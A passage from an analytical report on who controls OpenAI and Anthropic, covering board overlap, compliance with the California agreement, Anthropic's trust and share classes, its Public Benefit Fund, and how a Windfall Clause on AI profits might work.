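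The committee may also lack the staff to oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone helps them full-time. The group contrasts this with the OpenAI Foundation's hiring for its charitable work. In March 2026 the Foundation announced a chief financial officer and a director of operations, and began looking for an executive director. Inside Philanthropy reported that the post was still empty in mid-2026, and the Foundation had no chief executive in September.

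The shortage is partly the Foundation's own choice. Under the California agreement, the company must lend the Foundation whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the board could give the committee a team of researchers. Borrowed employees would be reviewing their own employer's work, so the Foundation might do better to hire some researchers itself.

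Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain raises the concern that he was forgetting the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. This may read too much into his answer, since he was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. But the concern does fit with how the Foundation has hired.

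### Two boards with mostly the same members

When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The California agreement required a second such director within a year. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, but both also joined the company's board, so neither counted. In September, about six weeks before the deadline, it met the requirement by appointing Paul Christiano. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

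Christiano is unlikely to be a passive director. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, until 2021, and then founded a nonprofit devoted to it. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify.

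Even so, Kolter and Christiano have only two of the 11 votes on the Foundation's board. The other nine directors also sit on the company's board, so as Foundation directors they would have to vote to overrule or replace themselves. They take annual training on their duties to each board, but they would still be judging their own decisions.

OpenAI wants the boards to overlap to "avoid fragmented governance". This concern is reasonable, because directors who also run the company know more about it than outsiders would, and two hostile boards could leave nobody able to act in an emergency. But the overlap removes most of the Foundation's value as an independent check. OpenAI could have kept much of the benefit with a Foundation board that had, say, four shared directors and seven of its own.

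Some of the shared directors have other business with OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo owned stock, and notes that Taylor's own company is an OpenAI partner. These ties don't show that any director made a bad decision, but they matter because the California agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent and lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

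### Has OpenAI kept to the agreement?

Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated the company compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, where there was no public sign of a breach. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The table lists the commitments that matter most for control.

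| Commitment | Critics' rating, September 2026 | OpenAI's position or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant | OpenAI says the Foundation can replace directors at any time |
| The company gets the Foundation's consent for major changes | Presumed compliant | No known change has needed consent |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant, because of the July incident and others | OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation |
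| The committee has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| The committee can halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| The company supplies the Foundation with staff and resources | Potentially noncompliant | The Foundation's board has the last word on what it needs |
| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Not yet due | Christiano's appointment met the requirement |
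| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant, because of business ties | Altman is the only director who works for the company |
| The company publishes an annual report on its mission | Not yet due | The first report was due around the end of October 2026 |

This is fairly mild for a review by OpenAI's critics. They found no definite breach, and OpenAI has since met one of the outstanding deadlines. *OpenAI Report Card* judges much the same facts more harshly, concluding that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". The disagreement is mainly about whether the commitments were demanding enough. For example, a company can keep its promise to have two independent voices on an 11-member board without giving them much power.

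The eight "presumed" ratings are also somewhat uncertain because outsiders cannot confirm, for example, that the committee's contract is in force or that the directors have completed their training. The annual report could settle several of these points, but the agreement requires it only to demonstrate progress towards the mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include much more, such as when the committee used its powers and how many staff it has.

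Taylor has defended the structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". OpenAI has a case, since most technology companies have no nonprofit that can replace the whole board or stop a product for reasons unrelated to profit. Anthropic's trust, the closest equivalent, elects only a majority of the board. OpenAI has also put a prominent figure who worries about AI on the committee that can halt its releases, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted the committee to approve everything. However, comparison with other companies is an undemanding standard for an organisation that used to be a charity.

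### What a stock market listing would change

Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that OpenAI may list its shares in 2027. A listing would not by itself end nonprofit control, because the Foundation would still appoint the directors for as long as it held its Class N shares, even if it owned a much smaller part of the company's equity. OpenAI could sell shares with no vote on directors to the public, but it would need the Foundation's consent to sell a new class with such a vote.

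The risk is that OpenAI's bankers or new investors ask for changes to the Class N rights and the Foundation agrees. The attorneys general would have at least 21 days' notice of any material reduction. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to promise that both the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

A listing would also make it much easier for investors to sue over how the directors balance profit against the mission. To sue now, they need 2% of the stock, which is worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. After a listing, $2 million worth would be enough. Some stockholders might sue because they think OpenAI is neglecting its mission, but those who had lost money would have a stronger reason to. The duty to consider only the mission should protect the directors when they delay a model for safety reasons. It would not protect them in the same way if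 they gave up profits for some other public benefit, such as cheaper access for poor countries.

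## Who controls Anthropic, and what has it promised the public?

OpenAI's nonprofit both controls the company and owns some of its stock. Anthropic has given these two roles to separate bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board, and the Public Benefit Fund holds about 5% of the stock. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who left OpenAI in 2020 and have promised to give away most of their shares, hold the deciding votes on most other questions.

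### Why Anthropic created the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, its reasoning began with AI's effects on people who do no business with the company. Customers and suppliers can bargain over prices and terms, but if hackers use an AI model to shut down a hospital, the patients will have had no chance to bargain with the model's developer over that risk. Anthropic expected AI to help and harm such outsiders more than most products do.

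It also thought an ordinary board would tend to neglect them, because directors answer to stockholders and are often paid partly in stock. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors may consider outsiders' interests, but outsiders can't replace directors who don't. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder".

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a Delaware purpose trust that shares the company's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their own successors, for renewable one-year terms. The trust owns a class of shares, Class T, that lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors.

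Most of Anthropic's directors answer to trustees who have no money at stake, as well as to investors, who are the only people an ordinary board answers to. This could matter if a rival were about to release a powerful new model and Anthropic needed two more months to test whether its own model could help terrorists, since investors might lose money if the board voted to wait. Anthropic gave a similar example in 2023, saying the trustees could make sure its leaders had reason to evaluate new models carefully instead of racing to be first. It did not expect the trustees to interfere in everyday business.

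However, the trustees can't order a delay themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. If the directors backed a release that the trustees opposed, the trustees would have to replace enough directors to reverse the decision, and the model might be out by then. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

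Anthropic must warn the trust before it takes certain major steps. Under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

### The trust's majority on the board

Anthropic phased in the trust's power. Under the plan Morley and colleagues described in 2023, the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. It argued that young companies work better with fewer people to consult, and that a gradual handover would give it time to correct mistakes in an untested design.

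The board later grew to seven seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust has had the right to fill four of them since February 2026. The trust filled the fourth in April, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps, a software executive, already held the other three.

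The majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, which left the trust with three of the six sitting directors, and loops found that the trust had still not replaced him in early October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote, so he could have won a vote in which the trust's three directors opposed the other three.

The vacancy was probably not a plot against the trust, since the trustees could have filled the seat at any time. Suitable directors for a company about to list its shares may be hard to find, and the board may never have divided in this way. But the vacancy is a reason to distinguish between having the right to elect a majority and having a majority.

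### How the listing divided the votes

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026), which described the offering to investors, sets out five share classes. Three of them carry no economic rights.

| Share class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
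| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most questions that go to stockholders. The founders' single Class F share gives them 50.1% of that vote, enough to win even if every other voting stockholder opposes them. Anthropic can sell any amount of new stock without reducing that percentage.

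The founders can use that power only if a majority of them, at least four of the seven, agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't form a majority, Lichtenberg reports, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A stockholders split 70 to 30 on a proposal, the Class F votes would too. A deadlock among the founders is therefore one of the few situations in which ordinary stockholders could decide the outcome.

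A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which republished a Reuters report on a draft of the filing. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, but the draft also counted founders' successors toward the three, so the arrangement may outlast the founders.

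Once the share has gone, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Only about a third would come up for election each year, which would make it harder for a new group of investors to take over the board quickly.

The draft filing justifies this arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have worked together for years, and their control makes it easier for Anthropic to turn down money. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on the danger of having to accept a high offer. He says that when Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter in 2022 than its advisers thought it was worth, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. PBC status gives Anthropic's directors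 more freedom to refuse such an offer, and the founders' votes make a hostile takeover very difficult.

The founders have already passed up some revenue. The draft filing says Anthropic chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Anthropic also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. These choices are some evidence that founder control serves the mission, but neither seems to have threatened the company's growth. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow the development of its most capable models unless the rest of the industry does too.

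### Investors with money but no vote

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, according to prospectus figures that Zinner cites. Both hold Class N stock, which has no vote for directors. At an ordinary company, investors with 28% between them could expect a good deal of influence over the board. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought another $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering.

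The listing also eliminated the only board seat reserved for investors, which Anthropic had created in 2023 to give them direct representation. Yasmin Razavi, who had held that seat, was still a director in October 2026. Under the new structure, the general vote and the trust fill all seven seats.

Investors can still influence a company through contracts. Several of the Class N holders supply Anthropic with chips or computing power, and their agreements cover, for example, when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that this doesn't show they have used these rights to put pressure on Anthropic. But the company has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026, and the board would still have to find that money if it held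 back a profitable model for a year.

### Who can overrule the trust?

The director in one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval. Without it, the trustees would have only three directors on the board, the same number as the founders can elect.

The trust's influence also depends on who can change its powers or abolish it. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also designed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained board seats. Reports before the listing put it at 85%.

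These rules were hard to check. The charter in force before the listing had no provision for stockholders to override the trust, as loops notes. It allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trustees agreed. The override was therefore probably in the trust's founding agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The charter also mentioned an unpublished voting agreement, which loops thinks might limit whom the trustees can appoint.

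The filing for the listing appears to give insiders an easier way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads it as letting the founders do so if the employees join them. This reading fits other accounts of the employees' Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI says Class E stock carries votes on specified protections.

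The reported 85% threshold and Mowshowitz's reading would give outside investors very different amounts of power. Suppose first that changing the trust takes 85% of the general vote. The founders' Class F share gives them 50.1%. They also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly 10% of all Anthropic's stock. Amazon, Google and the Fund hold about a third of the stock as nonvoting shares, so the founders have around 15% of the Class A stock, which adds about 7 percentage points to their vote.

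That would give the founders between 57% and 58% of the votes. To reach 85%, they would need nearly two-thirds of the votes that everyone else holds. Outside stockholders could therefore protect the trust, but they could not abolish it by themselves because they have only about 42%.

If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would need the support of only the employees, not the outside stockholders. Employees could be much easier to persuade, since many joined because they had confidence in the founders, and many own stock. The trust would still be a check on founders who had lost the support of their staff. But it would be a weak check in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, when staff had to threaten to leave to get their chief executive back, because Anthropic's staff could vote instead.

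There is a case for letting someone overrule the trustees, because they choose their own successors and could use their power badly. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust was an experiment and that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". According to KSL, the company's filing also provides for the Class T share to end, to keep "long-term flexibility". Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose.

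But founders and employees are an odd choice to override the trustees if the trust exists to protect people outside the company. Both groups gain when Anthropic grows, and they may sincerely believe that whatever helps Anthropic helps the world. An override that also needed the consent of a court or a public official would still guard against bad trustees, without leaving the decision solely to the people the trustees are supposed to check.

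### What the trustees have done

The trustees' known decisions are nearly all appointments. They have filled board seats with experienced executives, and two of the directors they appointed, Narasimhan and Liddell, were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee in October 2026. As far as is publicly known, the trustees have not removed a director or changed a decision about a model. They may have done more in private, since they also advise the company's leaders on major risks.

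Of the trust's five original trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. One seat was vacant at the time of the listing.

None of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. That description seems fair, though an experienced outsider may resist a chief executive better than a researcher would, and the trustees can ask experts for advice.

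A more worrying change came in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But banning trustees from owning stock achieves less if they can later take senior jobs at the company. A waiting period of a few years before they could take such jobs would help.

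The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be independent of management, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, shortly before its filing became public, Anthropic promised to put 5% of its stock into a new Public Benefit Fund. Kahn reports that the Fund will donate to philanthropic organisations and may support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lost their jobs to automation. It will therefore help selected causes and people, unlike an AI dividend that goes to everyone.

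The Fund has 846.8 million Class N shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, and about $75 billion when the stock closed at $88.91 on November 20. The stake is worth well under half as much as the OpenAI Foundation's.

Anthropic's board may add up to another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in its value. The possible total depends on whether each rise is measured from the previous step or from the starting value. If the company starts at $1.5 trillion and the steps compound, it reaches them at $2.25 trillion, about $3.4 trillion and about $5.1 trillion. If they don't compound, the steps are $750 billion apart.

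The table covers two cases, in which the company's value doubles or rises tenfold. Both start at $1.5 trillion, roughly what Anthropic was worth when it listed, and leave out dilution from later stock sales.

| | Value doubles to $3 trillion | Value rises tenfold to $15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| The board adds nothing | 5%, or $150 billion | 5%, or $750 billion |
| The board adds the maximum, and steps compound | 7%, or $210 billion | 15%, or $2.25 trillion |
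| The board adds the maximum, and steps don't compound | 9%, or $270 billion | 41%, or $6.15 trillion |

The steps almost certainly compound. Otherwise the board could give the Fund more than 100% of the company once its value had risen 25-fold, which can't be what Anthropic intended. If they do compound, the Fund's share would grow slowly, reaching only 15% after a tenfold rise in the company's value, whereas OpenAI's old cap would have given its nonprofit most of any very large gain.

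These additions are optional. A future board could decide that the company needs the stock to pay staff or raise money, and leave the Fund with its original 5%. That share would shrink as Anthropic issued more stock to others.

### Pledges by founders and employees

Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic stock to charitable causes. Each holds about 240 million shares, so together they have pledged stock worth around $112 billion at the offer price, considerably more than the Fund holds. Each would still have about $4 billion in stock.

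Employees have also pledged some of their stock. Anthropic says all the pledges together come to roughly 20% of the company, so about 7% would have to come from employees and any other donors.

| Source | Approximate share of the company | Value at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $70 billion |
| Co-founders' pledges | 8% | $112 billion |
| Employees and any other donors | 7% | $98 billion |
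| Total | 20% | $280 billion |

If everyone keeps these promises, Anthropic's builders will have given away an unusually large part of a very valuable company. But less than half of the $280 billion would come from the company or any other institution. The rest depends on individuals, who can choose their own causes and timing. Billionaires who make such pledges have a mixed record of keeping them.

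The founders can give away most of their shares without giving up control. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the Class F vote. If the seven founders gave away 80% of their shares, they would own about 2% of the company's stock and still have a majority of the general vote. This removes one reason they might have for delaying their donations. It also means that even if Anthropic's wealth were fully shared, the same people would still make the decisions about Claude.

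### Who can make the Fund pay?

Anthropic wholly owns the company that holds the Fund's shares, so it has set the shares aside but still owns them indirectly. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a separate legal entity that owns its stock outright.

An owner can normally choose who runs a subsidiary and what it does, so Anthropic's board has the final say over the Fund unless the company has bound itself in some other way. The board could appoint independent people to choose the grants, but it could also replace them.

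This form lets the board increase the Fund's holding as the company grows and learn from early grants before fixing a permanent structure. A company can also pay individual workers or invest in a business more freely than an American charity can. Nobody knows which people AI will harm most, which is a reason to keep the Fund flexible for a few years.

However, this flexibility makes it easier for Anthropic to withhold the money. The Fund has a claim on profits, but a growing company may not pay dividends for many years, and any dividend on these shares would go from Anthropic to its own subsidiary. To help anyone, the Fund has to sell its stock, give it away or get cash from Anthropic. If it did none of these, the other stockholders would have given up nothing. If Anthropic took the shares back and cancelled them, every other stockholder's stake would grow by about 5%.

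The stockholders may not have had a vote on the Fund. Business Standard reported that, before the listing, Anthropic asked them to approve the founders' new voting power, but the charter at the time let the board issue authorised stock by a simple majority. Investors who bought in November could read about the Fund first, but they won't vote on later additions to it if these remain at the board's discretion.

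If the Fund paid nothing, the people it was meant to help would probably have no case. Anthropic has promised them no particular sum, and PBC law gives them no right to sue. A stockholder who met the $2 million minimum, about 24,000 shares at the offer price, could sue. But most stockholders would gain if the Fund kept its money, and a court might well accept that the directors were waiting for a better time to spend it.

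State attorneys general can supervise the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity, but they would have much less authority over an ordinary subsidiary of a business. Anthropic's trust probably couldn't sue as a stockholder, because its one Class T share is below the minimum holding required.

The trustees could still do more for the Fund than anyone else outside management. They can elect directors who want it to pay and remove those who don't, unless the founders and employees overrule them.

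## How would a Windfall Clause work, and would firms honour it?

Under a Windfall Clause, a firm would sign a contract now to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. It would owe the money even if its later leaders objected. By contrast, Anthropic's board can decide whether to give the Public Benefit Fund more stock each time the company's value rises by half.

EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* traces the idea to a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) give the fullest version in *The Windfall Clause*, a report written at the University of Oxford with some funding from OpenAI. They define a windfall as an annual profit of roughly 1% or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world's economies produce in a year. They consider only who should benefit from advanced AI, not who should control it.

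O'Keefe and colleagues wanted firms to sign before anyone knew which of them, if any, would earn a windfall. Signing at that stage would have a low expected cost, because any one firm would probably never have to pay. Once a firm had become very rich, getting it to sign would depend on its goodwill.

### What a firm would owe

The firm would sign the contract with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public. The payment would be calculated from the firm's pre-tax profit, using brackets like those of an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below only as an illustration. The dollar figures use the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which projects a gross world product of $126.3 trillion for 2026. The last column shows what a firm with a profit of $3 trillion would owe.

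| Annual profit, as a share of gross world product | In 2026 dollars | Rate on profit in this bracket | Owed on a $3 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% | $11.4 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% | $347.4 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% | $0 |
| Total | | | $358.8 billion |

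The firm would give away about 12% of its profit and keep $2.64 trillion before tax. The higher rates apply only to profit above each threshold, so the firm would always keep more if it earned more.

The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. It is mainly meant to get the firm used to paying and to let the distributor practise with smaller sums. A few years of payments would also make it hard for the firm to argue in court that it never meant the contract to be binding.

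### How close firms are to the thresholds

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits equal to more than 0.1% of gross world product. Apple, the most profitable technology company, had profits equal to about 0.06% in 2018.

The chipmaker Nvidia has since passed the first threshold. It earned $120.1 billion after tax in the financial year that ended in January 2026, just over 0.1% of the previous year's world product. It then earned $58.3 billion and $59.7 billion in the next two quarters. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts the company's profit for the quarter to October 25 at $65.3 billion. If Nvidia earns the same in the last quarter, its profit for the year will be about $249 billion, or 0.2% of world product.

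Under the illustrative rates, Nvidia would owe about $1.2 billion for the year, or slightly more because the clause counts profit before tax. It paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in the third quarter alone. Its annual profit would have to be about five times as large to reach the 20% bracket.

Nvidia has made the largest AI profits so far by selling chips to the companies that build and run AI models, so a clause signed only by OpenAI and Anthropic would miss those profits. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, and it would have to earn more than four-fifths of that amount in a single year to reach the 20% bracket. Its investors evidently did not think this was likely soon.

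### Why a firm might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what signing in 2019 would cost an imaginary firm. The firm has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Money due that far in the future is worth much less today, so they discount it by 10% a year. The promise then costs the firm $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

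That figure depends heavily on how likely and how distant the windfall is. If the firm had a 10% chance of the same windfall in ten years, the same method would put the cost at about $170 billion. The clause is cheap only for firms that think a windfall is unlikely or far off. That probably described every firm in 2020, but investors now pay enormous sums for shares in AI companies because they expect very large profits. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that firms would become less willing to sign as a windfall came closer.

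In return, the firm might get goodwill from customers and find it easier to hire. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. The two groups may have differed in many other ways, so an AI company shouldn't expect a similar saving from signing a contract.

A better reason to sign is to avoid very heavy taxes or the seizure of assets. Governments might resort to either if a few firms became extraordinarily rich while many people lost their jobs, and a firm that had already agreed to share its profits worldwide might be a less attractive target. However, the contract couldn't stop a government from taxing the firm as well, and the combined payments could be very large. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a fair global tax, if there ever is one, should replace the firm's payments under the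 clause.

### Would American law allow it?

Shareholders might object that directors have no right to promise so much of the company's money. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can give to charity if they reasonably believe it benefits the company. Courts rarely second-guess them, but the gift must be reasonable in size. Judges have used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which is 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the only Delaware case on the point, the court accepted a museum gift that some of the parties valued at 15% to 17% of the company's net income.

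Payments under the clause could go well above that, since the marginal rate reaches 50%. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signs, and they compare it to stock options. In 2005, when investors valued Facebook at $100 million, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. Paying $5.3 billion to someone for running a $100 million company would have been absurd, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

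They also think shareholders could sue only within about three years of the signing, because each later payment would carry out an existing contract and wouldn't give them new grounds to sue.

This argument seems sound for a firm with a remote chance of a windfall, though no court has considered a Windfall Clause. It is weaker for a firm that signs when a windfall looks likely, because the expected cost is higher. OpenAI and Anthropic would have more freedom than most companies because they are public benefit corporations (PBCs). Anthropic has already accepted a definite cost by setting aside stock for its Public Benefit Fund.

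### Could the clause make an AI race safer?

A firm racing to build very powerful AI can go faster by doing less safety work. It has more reason to take that risk if the winner gets everything. Making the winner share the gains would reduce what the other firms lose, so every firm could be more careful.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, put this argument into a mathematical model. Each firm has a capability, which is how fast it could build the AI if it ignored safety, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. In a disaster, every firm gets nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how bad it is to lose. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

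Suppose the firms know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader then chooses

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead or a painful loss makes the leader less careful.

The clause makes the winner donate a share τ of the prize. Let d be how bad the firms think it is for the money to go to the chosen causes, on the same scale as e. The leader then behaves as if e had shrunk to

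e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

For example, if Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well, with d at 0.2, the leader chooses 0.72 and the chance of disaster falls to 28%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65, even though it would give away half the prize, because disaster is much less likely. The other firm's expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.47. The leader would do best by pledging about 65%, which is just enough to remove the risk.

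Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from signing in many such cases, especially when the race is dangerous. In their main example, two firms that don't yet know who is ahead would both gain from pledging the whole prize if d is at most about 0.4. With five firms, that limit rises to about 0.67 according to their formulas. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 45% with five firms and 23% with two, so five firms have more to gain from slowing down.

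These results depend on the strong assumptions that every competitor signs, only one can win, a disaster hurts them all equally, and the firms value the causes they pledge money to. The effect also depends on the size of the pledge. The rates O'Keefe and colleagues suggest would take only 12% of a $3 trillion profit, and in the example above a 12% pledge would raise the leader's safety level from 0.40 to just 0.44. A clause mild enough for firms to accept might therefore do little to make them careful.

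The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues consider whether firms would want to leave the agreement once they learned who was ahead, and conclude that firms rarely would. But their equations imply that a leader far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway gains nothing from the clause and has to give money away. This happens in 56% of races in their main example. Such a leader may not mind much if it likes the causes the money supports, but it would still be better off without the clause.

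### How a firm could avoid paying

Because they expect firms to look for loopholes, O'Keefe and colleagues try to close the obvious ones. The contract would count the profits of a firm's subsidiaries, so the firm couldn't reduce what it owed by moving money between them. Nor could it lawfully empty its accounts by paying dividends before it had paid what it owed.

A firm could also owe less by making less profit, which would be harder to prevent. If a firm in the 20% bracket spends another $1 trillion on research or staff pay, it owes $200 billion less, so the spending costs shareholders only $800 billion before tax. Some of that research might be worthwhile, but the firm would have a reason to do too much of it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider using the firm's stock market value instead of its profit. Managers would be reluctant to lower that value, but the firm could then owe money in a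 year when it made no profit.

A firm could also sell its technology to a company that hasn't signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the distributor would still get its share. That works if everyone knows what the technology is worth. But suppose an AI system has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 trillion, and the firm sells it for $1 trillion. Even if the whole price is profit, it falls in the 1% bracket, and the firm owes less than $9 billion. If the system then succeeds, its new owner owes nothing.

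The contract could forbid such sales, but John Bridge, in *The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, doubts that a court could do much if the firm made one anyway. Bridge was a law student when he wrote this and considered only English law, though he expects similar problems in countries with related legal systems. A judge awarding damages would have to estimate the chance that the firm would have earned a windfall. If the judge considered that chance "remote speculation", the distributor would get nothing for it. Courts can sometimes order a firm to do what it promised, but not if that would force it to break a contract with a buyer who had acted in good faith. Bridge concludes that a firm on the verge of a windfall would often save money by breaking its promise.

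He is much less worried about a firm that has already made the profits, because a judge could see them in its accounts. The contract is therefore weakest just before the windfall, when the firm's managers may know it is coming but the courts don't.

One of Bridge's suggestions is that the firm promise a special class of shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over a thing that money can't replace. A distributor that already owned shares when the firm sold its technology would also own part of the $1 trillion. OpenAI has promised cash under its former profit cap and shares under the OpenAI Foundation's warrant.

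A different problem, raised by the AI safety researcher Jan Leike in 2020, is that the firm could spend far more on lawyers than anyone had spent on writing the contract. In *Jan Leike on the windfall clause*, he imagines a firm with annual profits of $11 trillion and says it would be rational to spend up to $10 trillion on escaping the clause. At the illustrative rates the firm would owe only about $2 trillion, but that is still 200,000 times the $10 million that Leike considers an extremely generous budget for drafting the clause. He doubts that any court has dealt with such an unequal contest.

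More lawyers do not always help, because after the first few hundred million dollars of legal spending, the result probably depends mostly on the contract and the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues would also make the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and a distributor with a good claim to $2 trillion should have no trouble finding investors to fund its case.

A firm that earned several percent of the world's income could put pressure on judges and lawmakers, which may be a bigger danger than clever lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that no contract can fully protect against such pressure.

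### Harm without a windfall

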